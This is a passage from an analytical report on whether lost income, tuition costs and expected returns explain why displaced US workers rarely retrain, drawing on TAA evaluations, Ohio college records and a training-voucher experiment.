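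About 60% of eligible workers did not train, and most of these were non-participants. If the two groups' answers are combined in proportion to their size, a little over a third of those who did not train had found a job, about a third were not interested, and roughly 8% cited money. These are rough estimates. Even if everyone who found a job skipped training to avoid losing earnings, jobs and money together account for fewer than half of those who did not train. Lost income could explain a majority only if it also kept out some of the uninterested workers, and the survey doesn't show how many.

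Many workers couldn't weigh the offer of income because they didn't know about it. When interviewed, only 47% of non-participants knew that TAA included TRA, and 60% knew that TAA paid for training. All participants knew about TRA, but nearly all of them had received it. Because workers can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of, the low take-up rate is weaker evidence against the importance of lost income, and poor information is a rival explanation for why so few workers trained.

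The interviews also took place more than two years after the layoff, so workers may remember the job and forget the worry that came before it. With 334 respondents, the 36% estimate for those who had found a job could easily be off by five percentage points in either direction.

### What happened when the income rules changed

The 2009 law allowed a rough comparison between tuition aid with income support and tuition aid alone. TAA began to cover part-time courses, but only full-time students could draw TRA. State and local officials told D'Amico and Schochet's team that few workers chose part-time study and that the lack of TRA made it unattractive.

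This fits the idea that workers needed the income, because tuition was free in both cases. Part-time study is supposed to let people earn while they learn, but there was little work in 2010, and an unemployed part-time student would have had neither a wage nor TRA. Part-time courses also take longer, which would put some workers off even if the income were the same.

After Congress extended unemployment insurance (UI) in 2008 and again in 2010, claimants in states with high unemployment could collect it for up to 99 weeks without enrolling in training. Officials reported that workers then put off training, and that some lost their right to TRA because they did not realise that its enrolment deadline still applied while they collected UI.

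The likely reason is that the extra UI paid people whether or not they studied. TRA had offered those who enrolled an income beyond the first months of unemployment, but with the extra UI a worker could get a similar income for nearly two years while looking for a job. The delay suggests that the prospect of TRA had led at least some people to start courses sooner, but it does not by itself show that they would never have trained without it.

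The recession also made it harder to enroll. Other laid-off workers were applying to community colleges while state budget cuts reduced the number of classes, so TAA students faced long waiting lists, especially for health courses. Some could not find enough classes to count as full-time, which put their TRA at risk. Officials could not separate the effect of these delays from that of emergency UI, and nobody counted how many workers each held back from training.

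## Does retraining repay the earnings given up?

A worker who skips a course that would never repay its cost has made a sound choice. Low enrolment in TAA or at a community college therefore suggests a barrier only if the training was worth taking, and researchers disagree about whether it was.

The two main studies of TAA reach opposite conclusions. The Labor Department's evaluators estimated that the average participant was $26,837 behind similar workers, while Hyman found that workers in approved groups earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Studies of ordinary college courses find results between these two. Students lose income for about two years and then earn roughly 6% to 8% more than similar workers, although those who finish during a recession may gain nothing.

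### Four years after the layoff

D'Amico and Schochet also compared the earnings of TAA participants and the matched UI claimants. Participants spent an average of 79.8 weeks in the programme and earned much less for the first two years, as expected, since so many of them were in training. Surprisingly, they were still not clearly earning more than the claimants in the fourth year.

How they were doing by then depends on whom one compares them with:

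| Comparison group | Participants' earnings in year four | Weeks worked in year four | Extra pay participants need each year from year five to retirement to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched UI claimants | About $3,300 lower | About the same | $2,124 |
| Matched claimants who used up their UI | About the same | About three more | $757 |

Both comparisons have flaws. The full group includes people who found a job within weeks and would never have needed a long course. The second group leaves them out, but it keeps only people who had a hard time finding work, which probably makes TAA look more effective than it was. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two results as the lower and upper ends of a range.

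The loss of $26,837 per participant is an average over the full group. It includes the UI and TRA payments they received and the taxes they saved, so they ended up behind even though TAA had paid for their courses and given them an income. Taxpayers and everyone else lost another $26,965 per participant, which brings the loss to society to $53,802. D'Amico and Schochet point out that the programme could still be worthwhile if it made free-trade deals easier to pass, but that wouldn't make enrolling more worthwhile for an individual worker.

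These averages mix two kinds of participant. The half who drew TRA without taking a TAA-funded course stayed behind the comparison workers for all four years. Those who took a TAA-funded course did better. In the last quarter, their employment rate was 11.3 percentage points higher than that of comparison workers who had used up their UI, though they earned no more. Compared with the full comparison group, they worked about as much by the end but earned less in every quarter.

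So the courses look better than the programme as a whole, but they had not paid off within four years. One likely reason is that many people didn't use what they had learned. Of the participants who had trained for an occupation and had a job in the fourth year, only 37% worked in that occupation.

Older evaluations gave similar results. Leibenluft describes a study of workers from the late 1980s in which TAA training had no substantial effect on earnings for at least three years. A 2011 study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci, which he also reviews, found no gain for TAA recipients overall. Among recipients, however, training raised the chance of having a job by 10 to 12 percentage points and cut earnings losses by 8 to 10 points. People who choose to train may be keener to work than those who take only the payments, so the courses may not explain all of that difference.

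### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman got around the problem of choice by using the assignment of TAA petitions to federal investigators, which workers could not control. Supervisors assign petitions mainly according to how busy each investigator is, and some investigators approve far more than others. Similar groups of laid-off workers can therefore get different decisions by chance.

For each petition, Hyman measured the investigator's leniency as the share of that person's other cases that ended in approval. He compared petitions within the same industry, because some investigators specialise. When the investigator's approval rate was 10 points higher, a group's own chance of approval rose by about 6 points. The effect of approval on pay is then

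(difference in later earnings between lenient and strict investigators) ÷ (difference in the chance of approval)

His main estimate is that approval raised earnings by an average of $10,256 a year from the second to the tenth year after the decision. This implies that workers whose investigator was 10 points more lenient earned only about $615 more a year, which he divides by 0.06 to get the main estimate. Before the layoffs, the two groups' earnings did not differ, which supports the idea that luck determined which group a worker was in.

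The payroll records cover about 300,000 workers in 24 states and Washington, D.C., between 1990 and 2011. Workers in approved groups gave up about $10,000 while training. Over ten years, they earned about $50,000 more in total, after subtracting that loss. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and one-third from higher pay. The yearly gain shrank over time and was gone by the tenth year.

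The size of these estimates is a reason for caution. A gain of $10,256 a year for nine years comes to more than $92,000, which is well above the $50,000 total even after subtracting the earnings lost during training. Part of the difference is probably because the cumulative figure counts workers who have left the payroll records as earning nothing, while the yearly figure excludes them.

The estimates are also averages over everyone in an approved group, including people who never used TAA. Hyman puts participation at 25% to 45%. If the whole effect came from participants, they would have gained an average of about $110,000 to $200,000 each over ten years, which is hard to believe for people who earned about $27,000 a year before the layoff.

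The same arithmetic gives a higher estimate of the income each participant gave up, about $22,000 to $40,000, which is more plausible for a course of up to two years. If that is right, TAA's $15,000 a year covered much less of the loss than the $10,000 figure suggests.

Hyman also calculated an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the later gains would exactly repay the cost. For workers, counting only the pay they gave up, it is 49.5%. The return to society is lower because it also counts tuition, the harm that taxes do to the economy, and the fact that longer benefits tend to slow job searches. That return is 17% if taxes do no such harm, 9.1% if every dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, and zero if it costs an extra 75 cents. Hyman regards the range from 0 to 9.1% as a lower bound, since workers who never joined dilute the earnings gain.

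### Why the two studies disagree

D'Amico and Schochet suggest that four years may be too short to see the full benefit of long courses. Hyman's results don't fit that explanation well, because the gains in his data were largest soon after training and then shrank. A similar gain among the workers in the Labor Department's study should have been visible by the fourth year.

The recession is a better explanation. The workers in the Labor Department's study mostly lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and about half of the trainees finished their courses after the recession had begun. Most comparison workers had gone back to work while employers were still hiring. The layoffs Hyman studied span about two decades, so no single recession dominates. Research on college students in Ohio, described below, found that people laid off in 2006 and 2007 gained nothing from their courses, while those laid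 off a few years later gained a good deal.

The studies also differ in how they handle workers' choice to join TAA. When D'Amico and Schochet matched two workers, one may still have had a job lined up that the other did not. If workers with nothing lined up were more likely to join, the comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Hyman avoids this problem by comparing whole groups, whether or not their members later enrolled.

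His approach measures the effect of TAA only on groups whose petitions could have gone either way, and these may not be the workers whom trade hurt most. The plants he could match to payroll records were about 13% of those with TAA petitions in the period, and most were stand-alone factories. He also left out anyone who had earned more than $50,000 a year, so his findings provide little evidence about better-paid workers.

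Hyman's comparison is the better of the two for judging whether training can pay off, but his estimates look too large to take literally. TAA training seems to have usually repaid the earnings that modestly paid factory workers gave up, unless they had to look for work in a recession.

The disagreement matters for judging whether workers were right to refuse TAA. If the Labor Department's evaluators are right, people who turned the programme down in 2006 avoided a loss, but if Hyman is even half right, many of them passed up a return of 20% or more on their time.

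### College courses in Washington and Ohio

Most displaced workers who retrain do so outside any special programme. In *Further Education During Unemployment*, Leung and Pei (2020) counted nearly 88,000 people in Ohio who enrolled at a public college or technical centre after a layoff between 2004 and 2011, compared with 27,000 who trained through WIA. These students didn't have to study to receive an income, so they may be more typical of displaced workers who retrain than TAA trainees are.

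In an earlier study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan looked at workers in Washington State who lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s. According to Leung and Pei, the study's preferred estimate was that community college raised earnings by 6% to 8%, though the estimate varied with the statistical model.

That model compares each worker's earnings with their own earlier earnings. Leung and Pei tested it on data from a randomised trial of job training in which some applicants were randomly chosen to receive no training. They compared these applicants with similar people who had never applied. Neither group had trained, so a good method should find no effect. Matching people on three years of past earnings gave an estimate close to zero for those who had recently worked. The Washington method was less accurate, and adjustments that made the groups' earlier earnings look more alike sometimes made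 the error larger. The 6% to 8% estimate is therefore best treated as approximate.

Leung and Pei paired each displaced worker in Ohio who enrolled as a student with one who did not. Both had lost a job in the same quarter, were of the same sex and had similar earnings histories, and either both or neither had lost a manufacturing job. The students earned less than their matches for about two years, but in the third and fourth years after enrolling they earned $387 more per quarter, or about 7%. Leung and Pei followed the earliest students for longer and found a gain of 16% after ten years.

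Almost all of the early gain came from working more. Students were employed for 7.8 weeks in an average quarter and their matched partners for 7.2 weeks, at nearly identical weekly pay ($723 and $729). More than four years after the layoff, both groups were still earning less than in their old jobs. Retraining made up part of the loss but usually did not restore the old wage.

Whether a 7% gain repays the cost depends on what the worker would otherwise have earned while studying. For the invented worker from the earlier example, a 7% gain on the $42,000 job is worth $2,940 a year. At 4% interest, the time needed to repay the cost is:

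| Share of the year the worker would otherwise be employed | Total cost of the year | Years until a 7% gain repays it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $47,000 | About 26 |
| 60% | $30,200 | About 13½ |
| 30% | $17,600 | About 7 |

These are rough figures. Ohio's students enrolled for an average of 4.7 terms, more than one academic year, but some will have earned money while studying. If the gain grew over time, as it did for the earliest students, students would recover their lost earnings sooner. Even so, retraining for a 7% gain is a reasonable investment for a mid-career worker with weak job prospects and a poor one for someone who already has a job offer.

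The gains to people who enrolled may also differ from what others would have gained. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in their 2005 article, *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, that workers who went to community college in Washington State were better educated than those who did not, yet had earned about the same. The enrolled workers may have had more to gain from a course, or found it easier to return to a classroom. If the people who expected the biggest gains enrolled first, the next worker brought in by a grant or stipend would probably gain less than 7%.

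### The lock-in effect

Economists call the drop in employment and earnings during a course the lock-in effect. People in class spend less time looking for work and can't work as many hours, so they fall behind similar people who spend those months job-hunting.

Whether training pays can depend on the length of the lock-in, the period when trainees earn less because they are in training. Ohio workers who trained through the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) had earnings gains of about 4% by the third and fourth years, compared with 7% for all students. Leung and Pei attribute most of the difference to a longer lock-in among the WIA trainees.

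Recessions shrink the lock-in effect because people who do not enrol are not earning much either (bottom row of the table above). Workers in Ohio who enrolled long after their layoff were in roughly this position. Most had been out of work for some time, they had little or no lock-in, and their later gains were as high as 14%. This does not mean that waiting is wise, because people who enrolled late differed from those who enrolled early and had worse prospects to begin with.

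A smaller lock-in is only half of what a recession does. The job market when the course ends matters as well, and it can cancel the benefit:

| Year of layoff | Typical conditions during and after the course | Gain in the third and fourth years |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Some jobs at the start, few at the end | No detectable gain |
| 2009–2011 | Few jobs at the start, more at the end | 8% to 12% |

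Workers who lost their jobs at the bottom of the recession had also earned more beforehand than earlier cohorts, so part of this difference may be due to the workers themselves. But Leung and Pei cite earlier research that found the same pattern, with training working best when it starts while unemployment is high and ends when it is low.

A worker deciding whether to retrain in 2006 could not have known that the job market would be bad at graduation. For most people, that risk is therefore part of the decision, and it gives cautious workers with few savings a reason to take a job instead, even if training pays on average.

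Hyman's results only partly fit the lock-in theory. Workers from counties with above-median unemployment gained almost twice as much from TAA as those from other counties, which is consistent with the theory. But they also gave up more earnings while training, when under the theory they should have given up less. Hyman suggests that they trained for longer, which would fit the link between longer training and more lasting gains elsewhere in his data.

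### Short courses, long courses and health care

Jacobson and colleagues (2005) treat the earnings gain from retraining as depending mostly on how much training a worker gets. They start from research on ordinary schooling, where a year raises earnings by about 10% and the real rate of return is about 7%. A worker whose annual pay has fallen from $30,000 to $25,000 needs a $5,000 raise to recover the loss. At a 7% annual return, that takes an investment of a little over $70,000. They suggest 20 months of training, with $30,000 in direct costs and about $40,000 in forgone earnings.

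By the same reasoning, a course with a direct cost of $3,000, fairly typical of public programmes at the time, should raise pay by only 2% or 3%. The course may still be a good investment, but an evaluation could miss a gain that small.

This matters for evaluations of WIA. Leung and Pei summarise several, some randomised and some not, as finding anything from no effect to lasting losses for displaced workers. People who miss out on WIA training also often find other courses. In a 2017 survey by Fortson and colleagues that Leung and Pei cite, at least 34% of WIA participants who received only job-search help or advice trained elsewhere within 30 months. When the comparison group also trains, a study measures the added effect of the voucher, which may be much smaller than the effect of the training itself.

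Evidence that long courses pay better comes mainly from Hyman's comparison of states. The earnings gain did not fade over ten years in states where TAA trainees typically spent longer in training, but it did in the others. Hyman takes this to mean that short courses taught skills that were in demand for a few years and then became obsolete. About 62% of TAA trainees were in occupational programmes, which were usually shorter than college degrees, and approval had no detectable effect on workers' formal education.

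States with longer training may also have had better colleges or healthier economies, so the comparison does not prove that length was the cause. D'Amico and Schochet looked at individual trainees in a single period and found no link between course length and later results, though trainees who started sooner did better. This analysis was not causal either, and people who took longer courses had less time to show a gain before the survey ended.

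Gains from retraining faded for some workers even in the early years of federal programs. Jacobson and colleagues report Orley Ashenfelter's estimates for people who trained in 1964 under the Manpower Development and Training Act. In the second year after training, earnings were about 4% higher for white men, 12% for minority men, 18% for white women and 29% for minority women. The men's gains then declined significantly, but the women's lasted for at least five years. In Ohio, by contrast, gains grew over ten years. Ohio's students were mostly in community colleges, and about a quarter of them earned a credential within four years, so their training may have been closer to the kind that produces lasting gains.

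If longer courses do produce more lasting gains, lost income does harm that enrolment figures don't capture. A worker who can afford only six months without full pay will choose a six-month course and be counted as retrained, even if the gain disappears a few years later. Most of the Washington workers who enrolled completed only a few classes, but nobody has shown that money was the reason. Many may have found a job or learned what they wanted to know.

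The field of study seems to matter at least as much as the length of training. In Ohio, the gains came from students who moved into a new industry, especially health care. Among TAA trainees, women who trained for health-care practitioner or technical jobs, or for office work, did better than other women. Graduates of practitioner training were also among the most likely to find work in the occupation they had studied.

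Some of this advantage may come from the students rather than the courses, because nursing and technical programmes reject applicants without the necessary grades. The same may be true of science and engineering. Jacobson and colleagues note in their 2011 paper that these fields have high returns but that many workers enter them without the school mathematics needed to finish. They suggest the building trades and some health specialities as high-return alternatives that depend more on practical skill.

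Health care also doesn't explain the whole pattern in Ohio. Men gained 9% and women 4%, even though women studied for an average of 5.2 quarters and men for 4.2. Leung and Pei think the longer study may be the reason, because it left women less time to benefit before the four years were up. A course with a low return after four years may have a good return after ten, at least for a student with many working years ahead.

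### What this means for workers near retirement

Even a good course may not pay off for an older worker, who has fewer working years left to recover its cost. Jacobson and colleagues give an example in which training costs $10,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year, with 2% interest. After the cost of training, a 30-year-old with 35 working years left gains $40,000, and a 50-year-old with 15 years left gains $15,700. To gain as much as the younger worker, the older one would need a raise of about $3,900 a year.

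The payback times above are longer because they include a full year of lost pay. A 55-year-old who plans to stop at 65 has ten years to recover the cost. At a 7% gain, that is long enough for someone who would otherwise have worked for 30% of the year, but not for someone who would have worked for 60%. If the gain disappears after ten years, as it did in Hyman's data, the worker in the 60% case would not recover the cost at any age.

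The results for TAA fit the idea that age matters. Younger participants lost more at first because they trained more, but by the middle of the third year they were no longer clearly behind the comparison workers. Older participants were still behind at the end of the fourth year. D'Amico and Schochet explain that Congress gave some workers aged 50 and over a wage supplement as an alternative to training because courses might not pay off for people close to retirement.

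Older workers seem to act on the same reasoning. Among displaced men in Washington State with similar schooling, jobs and past earnings, those aged 20 to 24 were 23 percentage points more likely to enrol at a community college than those aged 55 to 60. Men aged 35 to 39 were only 6 points more likely to enrol than the oldest group. The older men who did enrol were almost as likely as younger ones to finish a class, which suggests that they could handle the coursework. Jacobson and colleagues add that people who enrol despite a short remaining career probably expect unusually large gains. Good results for older trainees would therefore be weak evidence that others their age should enrol too.

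Low enrolment among workers in their late fifties and sixties is roughly what one would expect if they understand their options. That probably applies to many of the older workers at the Washington paper mill, most of whom retired. Replacing older workers' lost income would make training cheaper for them, but much of the money would go to courses that don't have time to pay off before they retire.

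## Do more people enrol when there is less work to give up?

More young people enrol in community college when jobs are scarce. Displaced adults respond much less. In Ohio, losing a long-held job in a mass layoff led only about one worker in 100 to enrol at a public college.

The clearest studies of booms and slumps cover teenagers and people in their early twenties, so their results may not apply to a 45-year-old with a mortgage.

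### The coal boom

Public high school is free, so nearly the whole cost of finishing it is the pay a student gives up. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2005), in *Tight Labor Markets and the Demand for Education*, studied Kentucky and Pennsylvania, where the oil embargo of the 1970s set off a coal boom that turned to bust in the early 1980s. Mining's share of all earnings in Kentucky rose from about 3% in 1969 to more than 9% in 1977. Few of the jobs required a diploma. In 1970, more than two-thirds of coal workers in the two states had not finished high school.

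The researchers compared counties with large coal reserves to counties with little or no coal. They used the reserves to isolate the part of each county's change in earnings that came from coal, because local attitudes to school can't affect how much coal lies underground. When coal raised earnings per worker by 10%, high school enrolment fell by about 5% to 7%. Enrolment in grades 5 to 8, where pupils were too young for the mines, hardly differed between the two groups of Kentucky counties. The effect on high school enrolment was strong in Kentucky but much weaker in Pennsylvania, where the estimate for rural counties could be due to chance.

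However, the boom also reduced the wage gain from finishing high school. Between 1970 and 1980, men who had left school after tenth grade gained $3.85 an hour in coal areas relative to other areas, while high-school graduates gained $1.08. Students who stayed in school therefore gave up more pay for a smaller wage gain, and the study can't separate the effects of these two changes on enrolment.

Black and colleagues argue that a short boom should have little effect on enrolment, because it barely changes what a person earns over a lifetime. When they used ordinary year-to-year changes in county earnings instead of the coal boom, they found no effect on enrolment. This is some evidence against the idea that forgone pay alone determines whether people enrol, though a county's average earnings are a rough measure of what a teenager could earn there.

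### The housing boom

The rise in house prices between 2000 and 2006 is a better test. *Housing Booms and Busts, Labor Market Opportunities, and College Attendance* (Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, 2018) compares US cities where prices jumped suddenly with cities where they did not. It treats the sudden jumps as the result of speculation, since changes in the local economy usually affect prices gradually.

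The housing boom raised wages and employment among young adults who had not been to college. Men found much of the new work in construction, and women in finance, insurance and real estate. Enrolment at two-year colleges fell in the booming cities relative to the others, while enrolment at four-year colleges did not change. Among people born in 1983, the share who had ever attended college was 2 percentage points lower in the third of cities with the fastest house-price growth than elsewhere. Charles and colleagues estimate that the boom explains about a quarter of the national slowdown in college attainment.

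Unlike the coal boom, the housing boom had little or no effect on how much more a college-educated worker could expect to earn later, so a change in the return to college can explain at most a small part of the fall in enrolment. Rising house prices also made it easier for some families to pay for college, which should have raised enrolment. Enrolment still fell, so the wages these young people could earn by working must have reduced it more than the extra money raised it.

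When the boom ended, enrolment among new school leavers recovered, but the people who had skipped college during the boom did not catch up, even though they were still in their twenties. Charles and colleagues point out that as people get older, they have fewer years to benefit from college and their family obligations tend to grow. Workers twenty years older would therefore probably be even less likely to enrol when jobs disappear.

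### Unemployment and community colleges

Community college enrolment has risen in nearly every US slump since the mid-1970s. In *Labor Market Strength and Declining Community College Enrollment*, Goodman and Winkelmann (2025) measured the effect by following counties from 1990 to 2007. When a county's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, first-time community college enrolment rose by about 2%. Earlier estimates they cite range from 1.1% to 3.5%. Enrolment at four-year colleges showed no clear response.

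By one estimate, falling unemployment explains more than 60% of the drop in first-time community college enrolment between 2009 and 2019. When the pandemic sent unemployment soaring in 2020, however, community college enrolment fell by 9.5%, partly because colleges could not teach hands-on courses as usual.

A response of 2% is modest. If unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%, first-time enrolment would rise by only about 11%. We also can't tell from the county figures whether the new students had lost jobs. Many were probably school leavers who would otherwise have gone straight to work, and the count of first-time students leaves out any displaced worker who had been to college before.

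*The Impact of Local Labor Market Shocks on College Choice* (Hubbard, 2018) examines business closings and mass layoffs in Michigan between 2002 and 2011. According to a summary published by the American Economic Association, they led to a small rise in college-going among young people, all of it at two-year colleges. Hubbard's interpretation is that young people had less pay to give up by enrolling, and that this outweighed the damage that layoffs did to family finances.

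Students who enrol because of a slump seem to gain less than others. Goodman and Winkelmann found that the share of 25-year-olds with a two-year degree stayed at 8% to 9% after 2010, even as community college enrolment fell sharply, which suggests that few of the missing students would have graduated. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Turner found that local job losses raise enrolment but have little effect on degrees.

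Under Becker's rule, a person who would enrol only when jobs are scarce expects a smaller gain than someone who would enrol in any year. But Turner also found that states cut college funding in slumps, so crowded or cancelled classes may be part of the reason so few of the people who enrol in slumps finish.

### What happens after mass layoffs

The economists Andrew Foote and Michel Grosz studied mass layoffs across the United States. According to *The Effect of Job Displacement on College Enrollment* (Minaya, Moore and Scott-Clayton, 2020), they found that for every 100 workers laid off, about three more people enrolled at two-year colleges in the area within three years, and about two more earned a credential. That ratio of credentials to extra students is much higher than Goodman and Winkelmann's figures suggest, perhaps because short certificates count as credentials.

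Foote and Grosz had totals for each area, not records of individuals, so the three extra students could be laid-off workers, their children, or neighbours who saw little point in looking for a job. Fewer than three in 100 laid-off workers may therefore have enrolled.

Coal employment in Appalachia fell by more than half between 2011 and 2016, but Krause (2025), in *Adjusting to the Energy Transition*, found no detectable rise in college enrolment or degrees in the areas that lost the most jobs. Spending on government benefits rose there, mainly through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. If a shortage of places were the only problem, one would also expect students to move away from mining-related courses, but they did not.

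The Appalachian result is weaker evidence than it appears, because even the harder-hit areas lost only a few per cent of their jobs. If an area lost 1.6% of its jobs and three people enrolled for every 100 jobs lost, enrolment would rise by roughly one student per 1,000 young adults. Colleges in these areas already enrolled the equivalent of 234 full-time students per 1,000, so Krause's method would probably miss a change that small.

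### The Ohio records

Records that follow individual workers are clearer evidence. Leung and Pei found that only 4.4% of 2 million UI claims (87,760) were followed within two years by enrolment at one of Ohio's public colleges or technical centres. Women made up a third of claimants but 45% of those who enrolled. Workers who enrolled were also younger than other claimants, had earned less and had spent less time in the job they lost.

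The true enrolment rate is somewhat higher, because the 2 million claims came from 1.3 million people and the records don't cover private colleges, which enrol about 23% of US undergraduates aged 22 to 39. Even allowing generously for both, roughly nine in ten claimants did not enrol.

Minaya and colleagues asked how many workers enrolled because they had lost their jobs. They followed Ohio workers who had been with an employer for at least three years and left when it cut at least 30% of its staff between 2002 and 2009. About 9% later enrolled at a public college. This is higher than Leung and Pei's rate, partly because Minaya and colleagues counted enrolments over a longer period and included recent students.

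Many workers who had stayed in work throughout also took college classes. After three years, enrolment among displaced workers was higher by about one student per 100, and nearly all of the difference appeared in the first year. So about eight of every nine displaced workers who enrolled would probably have done so without the layoff. The effect was 2.5 per 100 when the analysis did not allow for each worker's own trend in enrolment. A Canadian study cited in the paper found an effect of between 0.6 and 1.3.

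The averages hide large differences between groups:

| Displaced workers in Ohio | Extra public college students per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| All, after three years | 1 |
| Manufacturing, after three years | 2.5 |
| Manufacturing, lowest-paid third in their firm, after one year | 4 |
| Manufacturing, middle third, after one year | 2 |
| Manufacturing, highest-paid third, after one year | 1 |

In most other industries, layoffs had no lasting effect on enrolment. These figures also leave out private colleges, and displaced manufacturing workers were less likely to choose a public college if there were many for-profit colleges nearby. Living near several public colleges made no clear difference.

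### Why so few displaced adults respond

A layoff should make training much cheaper. For the worker in the invented example, it cuts the pay given up from $52,500 to $25,200, and the raise needed to break even over 20 years falls from about $4,230 a year to $2,220. The average Ohio gain would be worth $2,940 a year to this worker, who would therefore enrol after a layoff, but not before, if they expected the gain to last 20 years.

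Yet only about one in 100 enrolled, even though the fall in forgone pay is more than five times what free tuition would save. Lost income could still be the main barrier. At least three explanations for the low enrolment are compatible with this, and one of them supports it.

Most displaced workers may have had more than a little work to give up. A worker who expects to find a job within a few weeks needs a raise of close to $3,460 to break even on retraining, which is more than the average gain in Ohio. Several years after the Ohio layoffs, displaced workers were only 10 to 12 percentage points less likely to have a job than similar workers who had kept theirs. Minaya and colleagues write that it would be surprising if more people retrained than stayed jobless. Even among enrollees, about half were working more than part-time in the quarter after the layoff, and most studied part-time.

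The timing fits this explanation. Leung and Pei found that claimants who enrolled did so an average of 11 months after the layoff. Many may have looked for work first and turned to college when they didn't find it, but some may have needed that long to choose a course or to hear that help was available.

The high response in manufacturing also fits the idea that people enrol more when they have less work to give up. Factory jobs were disappearing quickly in those years, so these workers were less likely than others to find a similar job. They therefore gave up less pay by retraining, but a new skill was also more valuable to them. The Ohio figures can't separate these two effects any better than the coal figures can.

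Another possible explanation is that older workers have fewer working years left to benefit from retraining. During the recession that began in late 2007, people in their mid to late twenties responded more strongly to the job market than others did, according to research by Andrew Barr and Sarah Turner that Minaya and colleagues cite. Half of the Ohio workers who enrolled after a layoff were 32 or younger when they lost their jobs. But age can't fully explain the pattern, because displaced manufacturing workers responded most even though they are among the oldest, with an average age of 44 nationally. The Ohio researchers had no ages for workers who didn't enrol, so they could not measure how much of the pattern age explains.

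The remaining explanation is a shortage of cash. A layoff reduces the income a worker gives up to train, but it also drains the savings they would live on while studying. Minaya and colleagues suggest that these effects may cancel out, which could be one reason enrolment responds so little.

The study's own results offer some evidence against a simple shortage of cash as the explanation. The lowest-paid factory workers were the most likely to enrol, though they probably had the least savings. If cash were the only obstacle, they would have been the least likely to enrol. Their higher enrolment is what we would expect if lost pay were the obstacle, because they had less pay to give up. But these workers were probably also younger, which would raise enrolment too, and more of them might have enrolled if they had had more money.

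The effect of losing pay is easier to see among people who were already students, because they had already decided that college was worthwhile. A 2018 study by Ost and colleagues, which Minaya and colleagues describe, followed Ohio students who had jobs at firms that made mass layoffs. Many of them lost their earnings, but they were about as likely to stay enrolled as other students, and they took more credits. For them, the extra time mattered more than the lost pay. But they had already arranged how to pay their fees and living costs, and few would have had a family to support. A displaced worker has to find a way to cover fees and living costs after the wage has stopped.

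## Does cheaper tuition bring more workers into training?

Cheaper tuition brings more people into training, at least among those who have already picked out a course. In two US trials, offering these people grants that averaged only $1,312 and $3,577 raised enrolment by 15 and 26 percentage points. But in an earlier experiment, enlarging a voucher that already paid most of the fees brought hardly any more people into training.

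All of these people had either gone to a job centre and qualified for training or applied for student aid. Many displaced workers do neither, so the effect free tuition would have on them is partly guesswork.

### Larger vouchers

WIA required local job centres to pay for most training through vouchers, called individual training accounts. Congress let the centres decide how much a voucher was worth and how closely counsellors should supervise its use. The Labor Department funded an experiment to compare the options, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Individual Training Accounts* (Perez-Johnson, Moore and Santillano, 2011) reports its long-term results.

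Between December 2001 and March 2004, eight areas, including Phoenix, Atlanta and Bridgeport, Connecticut, enrolled 7,920 people who qualified for training. About seven in ten were displaced workers, and the rest were other adult job seekers. Participants were 41 years old on average and had earned about $21,000 in the previous year. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of voucher and followed them for six to eight years.

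Guided Choice was close to what most centres already did. Everyone in an area got the same fixed amount and had to attend some counselling before choosing a course. Under Structured Choice, counsellors could pay much more, but they were supposed to steer workers towards courses with a high return and could refuse a poor choice. Maximum Choice offered the fixed amount and required no counselling after an introductory session.

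Counsellors mostly ignored the instruction to steer workers. They thought workers who chose for themselves would be more committed, and they didn't trust their own information about which jobs would pay. Structured Choice therefore became a larger voucher with more meetings. The averages for the voucher limits below come from *Larger Training Awards and Counseling Improve Cost Effectiveness, Long-Term Outcomes*, a fact sheet by Mathematica, the research firm that ran the study.

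| | Structured Choice (large voucher) | Guided Choice (standard voucher) | Maximum Choice (standard voucher, optional counselling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit on the voucher | $7,625 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Average voucher awarded | $4,625 | $2,861 | $2,888 |
| Received a voucher | 59% | 58% | 66% |
| Trained within three years | 73% | 71% | 77% |
| Completed a course | 62% | 58% | 64% |
| Earned a certificate or degree | 57% | 53% | 59% |

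The share who trained was 73% with the large voucher and 71% without it, a difference that chance could explain. About 1,100 people in each group answered the relevant survey questions, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about six.

This experiment is a limited test of cheaper tuition because the standard voucher already paid about 90% of the fees. Under Guided Choice, the average course cost $3,608 and the worker paid about $750. Under Structured Choice, the average course cost $4,947 and the worker paid about $320, a little over $400 less. The experiment had no group without a voucher, so it can't show how many people would have trained at full price.

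Workers may also not have known what was on offer. Only counsellors knew the upper limit under Structured Choice, and some people dropped out before they met a counsellor.

The extra meetings may have offset part of the effect of the extra money. Workers who could skip counselling were six percentage points more likely to train than those who had the same voucher but had to attend. Most of the difference in voucher use arose before any required counselling, and the prospect of a couple of meetings seems to have put off more people than an extra $1,800 attracted. After a letter explaining the rules, 74% of the Maximum Choice group came to the introductory session, compared with 67% of the Guided Choice group.

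That finding is less certain than it looks in the table. After 15 months, about two-thirds of each group had trained, and the gap between them appeared only later.

The large voucher had a clearer effect after people enrolled. Workers who had it were four percentage points more likely to complete a course and to earn a credential. They were also more likely to work in the occupation they had trained for (32% against 27%). In the last two years of the study they earned about $7,200 a quarter, over $500 more than the Guided Choice group. Perez-Johnson and colleagues project that gap to age 62 and estimate a net gain to society of $46,600 per person.

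I would not lean on a figure that large.

The gain is about 7%, roughly what Ohio's displaced workers got from going to college at all. But 27% of the large-voucher group never trained, and the rest spent only about two weeks longer in courses than the standard group. The earnings data also come from a survey that reached 3,264 of the 4,800 people the researchers tried to contact. *Managing Customers' Training Choices* (McConnell, Stuart and colleagues, 2006) had found few effects on earnings at 15 months and no reason to prefer any of the three vouchers. A safer conclusion is that a low voucher limit pushes people into cheaper courses more than it keeps them out of training.

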